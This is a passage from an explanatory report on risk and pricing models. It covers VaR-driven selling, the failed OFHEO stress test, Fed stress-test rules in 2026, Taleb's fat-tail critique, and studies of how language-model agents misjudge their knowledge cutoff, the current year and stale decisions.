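| Expected shortfall fitted to a stress period | 7.0% | 7.0% |

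If the model is fitted only to recent data, the capital requirement triples just as the bank is losing money. Adding stressed VaR reduces the proportional jump to 50%, but the bank still has to add the same 4.7 points. Fitting only to the stress period removes the jump, but the bank then holds three times as much capital in calm years as recent data would require. These results assume that the new crisis is no worse than the old one. Stressed calibration is a kind of historical replay, so it doesn't account for crises worse than the one it is fitted to.

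### Limits that force banks to sell

Banks also use VaR to limit how much their traders can hold. Suppose a trading desk has a VaR limit of $10 million. If daily volatility is 1%, it can hold about $430 million of an asset. If volatility falls to 0.5%, it can hold $860 million, so the limit allows larger positions in the calm conditions that often come before a crisis. If volatility then rises to 3%, the desk can hold only $143 million and has to sell the rest, even if its managers think prices are already too low.

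The length of the estimation window affects when the desk sells. If the desk estimates volatility from the last 250 days, then after 20 days of 3% volatility its estimate is only 1.28%, and its reported VaR is 3.0% instead of 7.0%. The desk would lose more than its reported VaR on about one day in six rather than one in a hundred. A shorter window corrects the estimate sooner, but it also makes the desk sell sooner. If many banks have similar limits, their sales push prices down and volatility up, which tightens the limits again.

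Parts of this loop have evidence behind them, but the loop as a whole is harder to measure. Tobias Adrian and Hyun Song Shin found in 2014 that large American investment banks kept their VaR roughly constant relative to their equity, so they cut their borrowing and assets as measured risk rose in the financial crisis. This fits the mechanism, but lenders were also withdrawing money from these banks, which would have forced them to shrink anyway.

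Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo studied a few days in August 2007 when many hedge funds that traded shares by computer suddenly lost money. In their simulation, a simple strategy of the same type lost nearly 7% in three days and regained most of that on the fourth. Because a change in what the shares were worth would probably not have reversed so quickly, they suspected that one or more large funds had been forced to sell. But they couldn't see the funds' trades, and either a lender's demand for cash or a VaR limit can force a fund to sell.

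### The stress test that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac passed

The worst failure of an official stress test involved Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy and guarantee American mortgages. A 1992 law required their regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), to base their capital requirements on a stress test, which OFHEO took almost a decade to develop. When the test took effect in 2002, three prominent economists wrote in a series published by Fannie Mae that a company that met the standard had an "effectively zero" risk of insolvency.

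Both companies reported more capital than the test required in all 24 quarters it was in force. In September 2008 the government took them over as insolvent, and the Treasury eventually gave them $187.5 billion. In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, Frame, Gerardi and Willen rebuilt the part of the test that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which made up about three-quarters of the companies' business.

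OFHEO had fitted its default model to loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never refitted it. Frame and colleagues gave the model the actual path of house prices and interest rates, so any error had to come from its estimates of how borrowers behave. It still predicted that about 0.5% of loans would default within two years, when the actual rate was 2.0% at the end of 2007 and 2.5% in 2008. Refitting the model every quarter on the previous seven years of data roughly halved the errors after 2006. In the older data, borrowers who had put down less than 10% were about four times as likely to default as those who had put down more than 40%. By the end of 2008, the refitted model estimated that they were 16 times as likely.

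OFHEO's scenario replayed the path of house prices in Texas and three neighbouring states from 1984 to 1993, when prices fell by 11% from peak to trough. In the crash that began at the end of 2006, national prices fell by almost 18%. The fall also came too late in the scenario. Prices rose by 2% over the first ten quarters, and new mortgages are most likely to default in their first few years.

The next table shows the loss on these mortgages under OFHEO's scenario, as a share of their unpaid balance. The law already required the companies to hold capital equal to 0.45% of the loans they guaranteed, so the test raised the requirement only if the estimated loss exceeded 0.45%.

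| Default model | When the loss first exceeded 0.45% | Estimated loss when the government took over |
|---|---|---|
| OFHEO's original | Third quarter of 2008 | 0.51% |
| Refitted every quarter | Fourth quarter of 2007 | 1.7% |
| Refitted, with more data on borrowers and local conditions | Near the end of 2007 | 3.7% |

Replacing the scenario with the actual fall in prices would have given a much earlier warning. The best model then shows a loss of 0.67% in the third quarter of 2006, two years before the takeover. But nobody in 2006 knew how far prices would fall. Frame and colleagues accept that a test isn't bad just because its scenario was milder than the eventual crash, since guarding against every possible crash could cost more than it saves. Their criticism of the ten quarters of rising prices is fairer, because OFHEO could have avoided that mistake without predicting anything.

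Even the improved test implies, implausibly, that the companies could have survived the same crash two years earlier with no capital at all. This is because OFHEO counted only loans that the companies already held, and more than half of the loans that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007. OFHEO left out future loans because it would have had to guess their number and risk, but by doing so it in effect assumed that they would add no losses.

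OFHEO had reasons not to change the model. The law required it to disclose the test in enough detail for anyone to repeat it, so it published every equation and parameter. Any important change required new rulemaking. The companies also had great influence over Congress, which controlled OFHEO's budget. Frame and colleagues argue that full disclosure turned the test into a compliance exercise and let the companies take risks the model missed.

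### American bank tests since 2009

The Treasury and the Federal Reserve had more success in 2009, when they tested the 19 largest American banks. Many observers credited the results with restoring confidence. As Frame and colleagues point out, the Treasury had also promised capital to any bank that fell short and couldn't raise it elsewhere. Investors may have trusted that promise as much as the test.

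The pandemic was a partial test of the Fed's annual stress tests. Unemployment reached 14.7% in April 2020, well above the 10% peak in that year's main scenario. In June the Fed published results for three new scenarios based on the pandemic. In the worst, the large banks' main capital ratio would have fallen from 12.0% to 7.7%. None of these banks failed, and as a group they ended the year with higher capital ratios than they started with.

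This is consistent with the tests having made banks hold enough capital, but the downturn was much easier on them than the scenarios. Congress spent trillions of dollars supporting households and businesses, the Fed restricted dividends and share buybacks, and house prices rose instead of falling by more than a quarter. The clearer benefit was speed, because the Fed could examine a pandemic recession within months, before most of the resulting defaults could have appeared in any bank's records.

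The direction of a scenario can matter more than its severity. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after rising interest rates had reduced the value of its bonds. It wasn't yet subject to the Fed's stress test, but even if it had been, the test would probably have missed the problem, because interest rates fell in the main scenario at the time. They also fall in the 2026 scenario.

### The rules in October 2026

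All 32 banks stayed above their minimum capital requirements in this year's stress test. The Federal Reserve Board (2026) projected that they would lose $708 billion on loans and that their combined capital ratio would fall by only 1.6 percentage points. These results don't affect the banks' capital requirements, which the Fed has frozen until 2027 while it revises its models in response to public comments.

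On 30 September, the Federal Reserve Board (2026) voted 6–1 (Campbell, 2026) to finalize changes meant to make its stress test more transparent and the resulting capital requirements less volatile. The changes grew out of a 2024 lawsuit, which Hintze (2026) describes as a challenge to the Fed's opaque models and their volatile results. The Fed will now ask for public comment every year on its scenarios and on important changes to its models. From 2028 it will also average each bank's two latest results, which it expects to help halve the yearly swings in capital requirements.

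TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade de teste* reports that Michael Barr, a Fed governor, voted against the changes because he believed they would significantly weaken the test. The OFHEO case gives this worry some support, since a bank that knows the models in detail can move into risks they underestimate. Annual comments might help keep the Fed's models up to date, or they might make every revision slow and contentious. The drawback of averaging is easier to predict. If a bank's projected loss of capital rises from 2 points to 6 after a market turns, the average is 4 in the first year, so the full increase applies a year later.

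Another change should make the test stronger. Banks with large trading businesses will face two different market shocks each year, and the Fed will count whichever causes the larger loss. This makes a bank less likely to pass only because the Fed chose the wrong direction for the shock.

The Federal Reserve Board's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued in April with two other bank regulators, replaced 2011 guidance on banks' own models. It is aimed mainly at banks with over $30 billion in assets. It describes validation before first use as the general practice and lists out-of-time testing (on data from a different period) among the ways to check a model. A bank that must use a model before validating it should consider limiting its use or monitoring it more closely. The guidance isn't enforceable, but regulators can act against unsafe practices that result from poor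 control of models. It excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators consider too new and fast-changing.

### Testing a pricer before deployment

A company that buys houses, or a retailer, can apply the same idea to its pricing software. It connects the software to a simulated market, then changes that market partway through while the software keeps setting prices. The simulation has to include the real delays. If sales take two months to reach the company's records, the software should not receive them sooner in the test.

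Suppose the company in the earlier example, which buys ten houses a day and owns a thousand, has agreed to buy another 200 and expects to sell each house for $350,000, at a profit of $7,000. If prices suddenly fall 10% and the company takes 30 days to correct its offers, it loses $28,000 on each house bought at the old prices.

| Houses included in the test | Number | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Already owned | 1,000 | $28.0 million |
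| Also those under contract | 1,200 | $33.6 million |
| Also those it agrees to buy in the next 30 days | 1,500 | $42.0 million |
| The same, if twice as many owners accept its offers | 1,800 | $50.4 million |

If the company tested only the houses it owns, it would repeat OFHEO's mistake and miss almost half of the loss in the last row. The same omission would distort a reverse test. Going by the first row, the company could survive a 19% fall in prices if it had $60 million in equity, but with 1,800 houses a fall of 11.5% would ruin it. Before launch, the company could cap daily purchases or arrange for them to stop automatically when acceptances jump.

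For a retailer, the simulated market could switch from demand of $100 - 2p$ to $60 - 2p$ in one run and to $100 - 4p$ in another. Software that updates the level of demand but keeps the old slope would do well in the first run and worse in the second. The retailer would learn this without losing real sales. The retailer should also test the software with missing records, prices of zero, and negative prices where they are possible, since much of the trouble at Interactive Brokers came from software that rejected a valid number.

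The results of a stress test depend on how realistic the simulated customers are. If the retailer builds them from its past sales, they will respond to a price cut as customers did in the old regime, even when the test includes a recession. The retailer can vary their behaviour, for instance by making some of them wait for markdowns, but it has to choose how many. The test also can't show how likely any scenario is, so managers still have to judge how much profit to give up to protect against it.

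Developers who know the stress-test scenarios may tune the pricing software to pass them. A separate team can keep some scenarios secret until the test, but each becomes less useful once the developers have seen the result and corrected the software for it.

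## Do rare events defeat statistical pricing and risk models?

A stress test covers only the events its designers think of. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader, argues that the worst losses come from black swans, his term for events that appear in neither the data nor the scenarios. He told Congress in *Report on the Effectiveness and Possible Side Effects of the Office* that nobody can measure such risks in a quantitative and predictive way.

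### The missing event

Taleb (2008), in *The Fourth Quadrant*, gives the example of a turkey that a farmer feeds for 1,000 days and then kills. Until then, each meal adds to the turkey's evidence that the farmer means well. A trading record can mislead in the same way. Suppose a position earns $1 on most days but has a 1-in-1,000 chance each day of losing $2,000. It loses about $1 a day on average, yet 78% of one-year records (250 trading days) and 37% of 1,000-day records show only steady profit.

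Longer records improve estimates of rare events only slowly. Taleb reckons it takes about 3,000 days of data to estimate the frequency of an event that happens once every 1,000 days, and 15,000 days if it happens once every 5,000. Even then, 5% of the 3,000-day records would contain no event. If the rarest events also do the most damage, the data are least informative about the largest losses. These figures assume that the frequency never changes, so a regime shift makes the estimates even less reliable.

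Taleb adds that a precise but wrong risk estimate is worse than none, because it encourages people to take larger risks. For example, the trading desk in the last section could double its position when measured volatility halved.

### Knight and Mandelbrot

The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from ambiguity in 1921, although he called ambiguity "uncertainty". Paul Davidson argued in 2010 that Taleb's argument is equivalent to Knight's, according to an abstract in the University of St Andrews' *Reviews of Taleb's Black Swan*. Davidson contrasts both with John Maynard Keynes, who saw uncertainty as a feature of the world rather than of our knowledge, so that there may be no fixed probabilities to discover. Regime shifts fit Keynes's view at least as well as Knight's, since more data from the old regime may not help us predict the new one.

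The mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot supplied the other half of the argument in the 1960s. He found that cotton prices made far more extreme moves than a normal distribution allows. He described large moves with a power law:

$$P(X > x) \approx C\,x^{-\alpha}$$

where $C$ is a constant and $\alpha$ is the tail exponent. The lower $\alpha$ is, the fatter the tail. *On the nature of the stock market* reports that Mandelbrot estimated an exponent of 1.7 from about 2,000 prices. Any exponent of 2 or less implies an infinite standard deviation, which would make most standard risk measures meaningless.

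Later data suggest a less extreme picture. In *Inverse Cubic Law for the Distribution of Stock Price Variations*, Gopikrishnan, Meyer and colleagues examined 40 million five-minute price changes for the 1,000 largest American companies in 1994 and 1995. They found a power-law exponent of about 3, which implies a finite standard deviation. But *Financial Return Distributions* (2021) cites many assets with other exponents or no power law, and concludes that the pattern is not a law.

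### How rare is a very large loss?

With an exponent of 3, a loss twice as large is $2^3 = 8$ times rarer. Under a normal distribution, a loss of 10 standard deviations is about $4 \times 10^{16}$ times rarer than a loss of 5 standard deviations. The next table compares the normal distribution with a Student t, a bell-shaped distribution with fatter tails. Both have the same standard deviation, and the Student t has an exponent of 3.

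| Daily loss of at least | Normal: once every | Student t: once every |
|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 44 days | 49 days |
| 5 standard deviations | 13,900 years | 2.5 years |
| 10 standard deviations | $5 \times 10^{20}$ years | 19 years |
| 25 standard deviations | $10^{135}$ years | 295 years |

The normal figures come from *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?* by Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008). They were responding to the finance chief of Goldman Sachs, who said in August 2007 that the bank had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". They dismissed fat tails as an excuse because even a probability $10^{100}$ times higher would make no practical difference. But with a tail exponent of 3 the increase is far larger than that, and one such day in 295 years is at least conceivable. If days are independent, it is still not conceivable that several would occur in a row.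 More likely, volatility had jumped and Goldman was measuring the moves with an outdated standard deviation.

At 2 standard deviations the two columns nearly agree, so a bank can't tell from ordinary days which distribution applies. The size of a large loss is also harder to predict with a fat tail. Under the normal distribution, losses beyond 4 standard deviations average about 4.2 standard deviations. Under a power law with an exponent of 3, losses beyond any high threshold average one and a half times that threshold.

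### Why averages settle slowly

An average settles quickly if no single observation can move it much. In Taleb's example, adding the heaviest person on the planet to a sample of 1,000 people barely changes their total weight, but adding Bill Gates multiplies their total wealth by more than 100,000. The sample's average wealth is stable but far too low without Gates, and adding him makes it depend almost entirely on one person.

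Taleb (2018), in *How Much Data Do You Need?*, calculates how many observations a fat-tailed distribution requires for their average to be as reliable as the average of 30 normal observations. A Student t with an exponent of 3 requires 120, and a one-tailed Pareto distribution with the same exponent requires 543. With monthly data, collecting these samples would take 10 and 45 years, compared with two and a half years for the normal sample. An exponent near 1.14, which corresponds to 20% of people owning 80% of the wealth, requires more than a billion observations.

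### The fourth quadrant

Taleb sorts decisions by how fat the tails are and by whether the decision-maker cares about an event's size or only about whether it happens, and he doesn't claim that statistics fails for all of them. His technical paper *Errors, Robustness, and The Fourth Quadrant* (Taleb, 2008) uses the same classification.

| | Only whether it happens matters | Size matters too |
|---|---|---|
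| Thin tails | First quadrant: statistics works very well | Third quadrant: statistics works well |
| Fat tails | Second quadrant: use the best model available | Fourth quadrant: don't rely on a model |

A bet on whether oil will fall tomorrow pays the same for a fall of $1 or $50, so it belongs in the second quadrant. A trader who owns oil futures is in the fourth. Taleb also puts unknown distributions in the fat-tailed row. This is cautious, but it means a firm can end up in the fourth quadrant just because nobody knows the distribution.

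### Jorion's defence of value at risk

The finance professor Philippe Jorion was the best-known defender of VaR. In *Risk2*, Jorion (1996) conceded that VaR estimates contain sampling error but called the measure indispensable. He and Taleb argued about it in 1997. According to Taleb's *Against Value-at-Risk* (1997), Jorion wanted to supplement VaR with other methods, whereas Taleb wanted to suspend its use as potentially dangerous malpractice.

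One of their disagreements was about whether volatility can be measured accurately. Jorion argued that daily volatility can be estimated much more precisely than the average daily return. Taleb replied that volatility was itself too volatile for that. Jorion is right if returns are normal. If the standard deviation is 1%, a year of data measures it to within about 0.045 percentage points, or 4.5% of its value. The error on the average return is about 0.063 points, which is larger than the average return on most share indexes. But the formula behind the 4.5% works only if the tail exponent is above 4. With an exponent of 3, a single day can greatly change the volatility estimate.

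How much this matters depends on the confidence level at which a bank measures VaR. If returns follow the Student t distribution in the earlier table and the bank knows the true standard deviation, a normal model overstates the 95% VaR by about a fifth, but understates the 99% VaR by 11% and the 99.9% VaR by nearly half. So Jorion's argument holds for fairly common losses, and Taleb's for the ones that threaten a bank's survival.

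Defenders of VaR also said that it would have prevented the losses at Orange County, California, and Procter & Gamble, which had both made heavily leveraged bets on interest rates. Taleb answered that nobody needed to calculate a probability to see the danger. If a firm has borrowed so much that its assets are ten times its capital, a 10% fall in the value of those assets bankrupts it.

Taleb predicted that banks would use VaR as an "alibi", blaming their losses on unforeseeable events. He offered little evidence that VaR itself made banks take more risk. In *Fallacies about the effects of market risk management systems*, Jorion disputes the related claim that risk systems made markets more volatile in 1998.

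Taleb wanted risk managers to replace VaR with a list of crisis scenarios and the loss in each, without probabilities. Jorion (2001) objected, in a review of Taleb's book *Fooled by Randomness*, that this is no different from stress testing and is limited by people's ability to imagine bad scenarios. By 2008 Taleb was calling stress testing a "sucker's method" because firms usually base the scenarios on the past. Jorion agreed with him that recent data are inadequate for measuring infrequent risks.

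### Models built for the tail

Extreme-value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with very large or small observations. The analyst picks a high threshold $u$ and fits a curve only to the losses beyond it. For a wide range of distributions, if $u$ is high enough, the chance that such a loss exceeds the threshold by more than $y$ is approximately

$$P(X > u + y \mid X > u) \approx \left(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\beta}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

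where $\beta$ is a scale and $\xi$ is $1/\alpha$ for a power law. The analyst can then estimate the chance of losses larger than any in the data, which a historical replay leaves out.

*Evaluating probabilities without model risk* (2025) fits a normal distribution to daily returns on the Dow Jones share index from 2015 to 2022, with a standard deviation of 1.187%. On 12 and 16 March 2020 the index lost 10.52% and 13.84% (in logarithms, or about 10% and 13% in ordinary terms). These falls were about 9 and 12 standard deviations, even though the data used to estimate the standard deviation include both days. The paper calculates an upper bound on the chance of extreme losses instead of relying on one distribution.

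The weakness of extreme-value theory is that small errors in the exponent have large effects. Suppose a portfolio loses 2% or more on one day in 100. With an exponent of 3, it loses 20% or more about once in 400 years, but with an exponent of 2, about once in 40. Taleb estimated exponents for thousands of economic series and found an average error of more than 1, so he would regard both answers as compatible with the data. He is more favourable in his later technical book, *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), where he recommends calculating the average from an estimated exponent because this works better than averaging the observations directly. The method still assumes that the tail stays the same, and a regime shift can change it.

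A causal explanation would make it safer to extrapolate. Xavier Gabaix and others proposed that trading volumes have a tail exponent of 1.5 and that prices move with the square root of volume. A price move twice as large then requires four times the volume, and volumes that large are $4^{1.5} = 8$ times rarer, which gives price moves an exponent of 3. But some assets have other exponents, which is evidence against this as a general explanation.

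Volatility models instead produce fat tails by letting the standard deviation change. Suppose it is 1% on nine days in ten and 3% on the tenth. The overall standard deviation is 1.34%, and a normal distribution with that figure predicts a loss of 5% or more once in about 41 years. The model with two volatilities predicts one every 209 days. But it predicts a 20% loss only once in three billion years, because its volatility never exceeds 3%. ARCH models, in which each large move raises the next day's volatility, have no such ceiling.

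Taleb rejected ARCH models for risk management in 1997, saying that they had failed in many dealing rooms. In *Comments on Comments* (2007), he accepted a normal distribution with random volatility for events with a probability down to about 5%, and used the Student t distribution for rarer ones. So by then, at least, he was objecting to how far people extrapolated such models.

### Events that people had named

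Several supposedly unforeseeable events had been discussed in advance. CME had warned of negative oil prices, and bank analysts had published a scenario in which house prices fell. Taleb himself wrote in 2006 that Fannie Mae seemed to be "sitting on a barrel of dynamite", and he credits the physicist Albert-László Barabási with warning of a New York blackout like the one in 2003.

These cases refute the strongest version of Taleb's argument. In 1997 he conjectured that nothing truly harmful can be predictable, because people prepare for what they expect. Many firms did not prepare for the oil crash or the housing crash, though they could have read warnings about both. But the warnings don't show that anyone could have estimated the probabilities. The bank analysts gave their "meltdown" a 5% chance, and CME gave no probability. People also remember the warnings that came true and forget the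 others, so a list of successful warnings can't show how reliable such warnings are.

Taleb based his warning about Fannie Mae on how much it stood to lose, not on a date or a probability. The size of a potential loss is easier to find out than its timing.

### What statisticians thought of Taleb

In 2007 *The American Statistician* published several responses to Taleb's *The Black Swan*, which are excerpted on a University of St Andrews page. Robert Lund agreed that the extremes of a distribution often matter more than its average, but called the book "ubiquitously naive" about statistics. Peter Westfall and Joseph Hilbe recommended it for its ideas, but accused Taleb of making the error he warns against by generalising about all statisticians from a small and biased sample. Aaron Brown, a friend of Taleb's, thought he was "maybe 20 percent wrong", but on issues central to statistical practice,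 and that little in the book was new to statisticians.

Taleb answered that he was criticising statistics only in a narrow but consequential set of circumstances. He praised its success with measurement errors, gambling, and experiments where an outlier counts as just one more observation. This reply is easier to defend than the book's description of the bell curve as a "Great Intellectual Fraud".

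Lund also discusses a casino whose worst losses had nothing to do with gambling, including one that followed the kidnapping of the owner's daughter. Lund asks what the casino's model was supposed to represent. If it was the odds at roulette, the model could have been right about them and still left the casino exposed to other losses, such as the one after the kidnapping.

### Everyday prices

Taleb's critique establishes that estimates of very small probabilities are unreliable when tails are fat, and that a firm shouldn't depend on them for its survival. This doesn't mean a shop should distrust its sales forecast, because Taleb's own rules exempt ordinary payoffs. An airline that misjudges demand for a $400 seat can't lose $4 million on it, and a shop whose price is slightly wrong loses very little. Even if nobody buys, the shop loses no more than that product's revenue and unsold stock.

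Pricing models can also fail without a rare event. Zillow wrote down its unsold homes by only 7.5%, after price growth had merely slowed. The airline whose full-fare forecast kept falling lost revenue without any shock. A regime shift can move even a thin-tailed market to a new level, and extreme one-day losses in a fat-tailed market don't require a regime shift, so a firm that protects itself against extreme losses may still charge the wrong price every day.

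The distinction is less clear when many small decisions are exposed to the same risk. A company that buys homes can't lose more on a house than the purchase price, but if it owns a thousand houses bought with borrowed money, a moderate fall in the market can ruin it. The senior mortgage tranches were in the fourth quadrant from the start, because they lost money only in extreme conditions.

### Limiting exposure and what it costs

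Taleb recommends changing the exposure instead of improving the forecast. A firm can do this, which he calls "clipping tails", by holding spare capital, borrowing less, capping its positions or buying insurance. Barton removed the exposure altogether when he closed Zillow's home-buying business.

The company in the earlier example has $60 million in equity, expects to make $7,000 on each $350,000 house, and would like to hold 1,000 of them. The next table shows how many houses it could hold and still survive a sudden fall in prices.

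| Fall to survive | Loss per house | Most houses it can hold | Profit given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $28,000 | 2,142 | None |
| 20% | $63,000 | 952 | 5% |
| 30% | $98,000 | 612 | 39% |
| 100% | $343,000 | 174 | 83% |

The company has to decide whether allowing for a 30% fall is enough, though it doesn't need to know how likely such a fall is. Jorion's point about imagination applies to that decision. Only the option in the last row avoids the decision, and few businesses could afford that option.

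Investors can apply the same principle to a portfolio. In a passage quoted in *Book Review*, Taleb suggests putting 85 to 90% of one's money in extremely safe assets such as Treasury bills and the rest in very risky ones. With 90% in bills, the most an investor can lose is about 10%. But if bills yield 3% and an ordinary share portfolio returns 7%, the risky tenth has to return 43% a year for the whole portfolio to match that.

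Options can also cap a loss. Jorion called them "an expensive form of insurance", citing research that option prices usually imply more volatility than actually occurs, even over long periods. Taleb thought they were generally too cheap. Even if Jorion is right, a firm that would otherwise go bankrupt may sensibly pay more than the expected payout, as homeowners do for fire insurance, but a firm that could absorb the loss would mostly be wasting the premium.

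Taleb says of spare capacity that "you certainly pay for it", and the firm pays every year, but the benefit may not come for decades. If house prices fall 30% once in fifty years, a rival without a cap will usually report higher profits in the other forty-nine. Managers whose bonuses depend on this year's results have little reason to keep the cap.

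## Do language-model agents act on an outdated picture of the economy?

The pricing models in earlier sections learned from a firm's own records. Some firms and investors now hand economic decisions to language models, which learn to predict the next word from a vast body of text. A language model becomes an agent when it has tools for searching the web, setting prices or placing orders. Much of its picture of the economy comes from text written before a cutoff date.

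A language-model agent's picture of the economy can be out of date for three reasons. Its training data end at a cutoff date, so it has no record of later events. It may also assume the wrong date and treat old figures as current. Finally, a decision that was right when the agent made it may be wrong by the time it takes effect. A web search can supply missing facts, but it cannot correct a decision the agent has already made.

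### Facts that stop at the cutoff

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contain little or no information. Suppose an agent runs a shop and prices a product at $11, which is 10% above the $10 wholesale cost in its training data. American consumer prices rose by about 13% between June 2021 and December 2023. If the product's wholesale cost rose by the same percentage, the shop now pays $11.30 and loses 30 cents on every sale.

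Developers usually publish a model's knowledge cutoff, but it can be a poor guide to what the model can recall. Qian, Wang and colleagues tested this in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) with FinDendro, a set of 2,226 dated American facts from 1999 to 2026. It covers the month-end share prices of 50 companies, the Federal Reserve's rate decisions, and twelve monthly series such as inflation and mortgage rates. The model has to pick the right value from a short list without looking it up.

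Repeating the previous month's value correctly answers 47% of the numerical questions, so the researchers excluded those questions when they measured knowledge. They also weighted the Federal Reserve questions so that a model couldn't score well by always answering "unchanged". Guessing would get about 27% of the remaining 1,340 facts right. In a separate question about each of the 2,226 facts, the model chose a value and said whether it knew the value or was guessing.

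| Model | Correct | Claimed to know | Correct when it claimed not to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 34% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43% | 48% | 29% |

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, could supply many facts that it reported not having. For an agent running a shop, this is mostly harmless, because the worst result is an unnecessary search. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, was overconfident, which is more dangerous. It reported having 53% of the macroeconomic figures but got only 32% right, so an agent built on it might skip a search it needed.

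Llama's accuracy fell to chance after the second quarter of 2021, although Meta states a knowledge cutoff of December 2023. Between those dates, the Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate from near zero to more than 5%. The test's wrong answers differ from the right one by only about a typical month's change, so a model could fail it and still have learned that rates had risen a lot.

A test based on news gives a much later date for the same model, Llama 3.3: October 2023. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński et al., 2025) asked models 1,713 questions about events from 2021 to 2025 and used a change-detection algorithm to find the date after which their answers suddenly got worse. Both results can be right, because many outlets report a major news event, while far fewer texts mention the exact exchange rate for a given month. A firm should therefore test its agent on the kind of facts the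 agent will use.

Some models have no single knowledge cutoff. On a scale from 0 to 2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 for events before February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. The stated cutoff of January 2025 matches the last drop, but a firm relying on it would miss that the model's knowledge gets patchier almost two years earlier.

Asking the model for its cutoff is even less reliable. Grok-4 answered November 2023, a year earlier than both the measured date and the one xAI states. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B answered September 2021, although OpenAI states July 2024 and the measured drop came in September 2023. GPT-OSS-120B also attempted about two-thirds of the questions about events after that drop, and its average score for them was only 0.19. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95% of the questions about events after its last drop. Declining is much safer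 for an agent that handles money because it gives the agent a reason to search.

### The wrong year

Developers often put today's date in an agent's instructions, but *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) found that this may correct only the year the model states when asked.

They compared that stated year with the year implied by the model's grammar. Given "In 1960 there", a model should continue with "was" or "were", and given a future year, with "will" or "is". The implied current year is the first for which the past tense is no longer more likely. In 13 models not yet trained to follow instructions, the implied year was on average within about ten months of the end of the training data.

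The researchers then tested a small model, with one billion parameters, that they had trained to use a year given in its instructions. They told it that the current year was 1900, then 1901, and so on up to 2250. The year it stated matched the given year in 94.6% of cases, but the year implied by its verb tenses matched in only 1.7% and always fell between 2019 and 2030. Editing the model's weights directly could move the implied year close to a target, but the stated year then stayed at 2022 or 2023. The stated and implied years seem to depend on different mechanisms.

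Larger models did somewhat better. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B always stated the year it had been given, and its verb tenses matched that year in 53.3% of cases. No other model in the comparison reached 40%.

These figures probably exaggerate the problem for a working agent. Only an exact match counted as a success, and most of the target years were decades or centuries away, whereas an agent in use is typically a year or two past its cutoff. When the researchers told the small model that it was 2029, its verb tenses shifted to 2029, but when they told it that it was 2041, the tenses shifted only to 2024. The study also didn't test decisions. An agent might correctly report that it is October 2026 and still treat a mortgage rate from 2024 as the latest one, but verb tenses can't show how often that happens.

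FinDendro gives a similar result for facts. When Qian and colleagues told GPT-5 to answer as if it were a date just before each outcome, the share of answers in which it claimed prior knowledge fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy fell only from 76% to 75%.

Both studies used models that were older or smaller than the best ones available in late 2026. Newer models have later cutoffs and may handle dates better, but their training data still ends at a fixed date.

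### A good decision that goes stale

An agent with perfect information can still go wrong if time passes before its decision takes effect. Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat (2026), in *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action*, call this time the execution gap. It is the first part of the commitment gap, which lasts until the firm learns the outcome. If a fact changes at a constant rate $\lambda$, the chance that it still holds when the agent acts is

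$$e^{-\lambda \Delta_{\text{fresh}}} \times e^{-\lambda \Delta_{\text{act}}}$$

where $\Delta_{\text{fresh}}$ is the age of the information at the moment of decision and $\Delta_{\text{act}}$ is the execution gap. The first factor can't exceed 1, so the second sets an upper limit, which Merimi and colleagues call the freshness ceiling. Suppose a supplier's price has a 2% chance of changing each hour. After 24 hours, the chance that it hasn't changed is $0.98^{24}$, or about 0.62, even if the agent checked it at the moment of decision.

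| Hours from decision to action | Price checked at the moment of decision | Price already six hours old |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| 6 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| 24 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| 72 | 0.23 | 0.21 |

For a decision that takes effect after three days, checking the price again just before deciding makes almost no difference. The probability that all the facts behind a decision still hold falls with each extra fact it relies on. If a decision relies on three independent facts, each with a 2% chance of changing per hour, the probability that all three still hold after 24 hours is only 0.23.

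The constant rate is a convenient assumption that would fail in a regime shift. If the hourly chance of a change jumps to 10% during a crisis, a given fact has a 0.08 probability of staying unchanged for 24 hours. However, a fact can change without making the decision wrong. An agent that has ordered stock at $10 doesn't need to reconsider if the price rises to $10.01.

Only information that arrives after the decision makes it possible to exceed the ceiling. Merimi and colleagues tested this with invented decisions, so that no model could have read the answers in training. In one, an assistant picks a restaurant at 13:05 for dinner at 20:30. At 18:40 the grid operator announces emergency works that will cut power to every area supplied by one substation. Those areas include the restaurant's district, but the notice doesn't name the restaurant.

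In one set of tests, later news made 48 of 75 decisions wrong. Without that news, every model scored 36%, the share of decisions that were still right. The researchers then used a keyword search to match each news item with the decisions it might affect, and let the model reconsider. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 97.3%, GPT-6.1 Sol 98.7% and Qwen3-235B 85.3%.

Keyword matching works less well when the news mentions only something the decision indirectly depends on, like the substation. In a second set of 128 decisions, it found 62% of the notices that mattered, and Claude scored 78.9%. The researchers had Claude write down, at the time of each decision, which events would spoil the plan. Adding these conditions to the search raised the share of notices found to 92% and Claude's score to 91.4%.

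The agent also has to leave sound decisions alone. If it always changes course when decisive news arrives, and never does so otherwise on a decision that needs changing, its accuracy is

$$(1-\pi)K + \pi\rho$$

where $\pi$ is the share of decisions that should change, $\rho$ the chance that the decisive news reaches them, and $K$ the chance that the agent keeps a decision that should stand. With half the decisions needing a change and 92% of the news getting through, an agent that keeps every sound decision scores 96%. One that keeps only 40% of them scores 66%.

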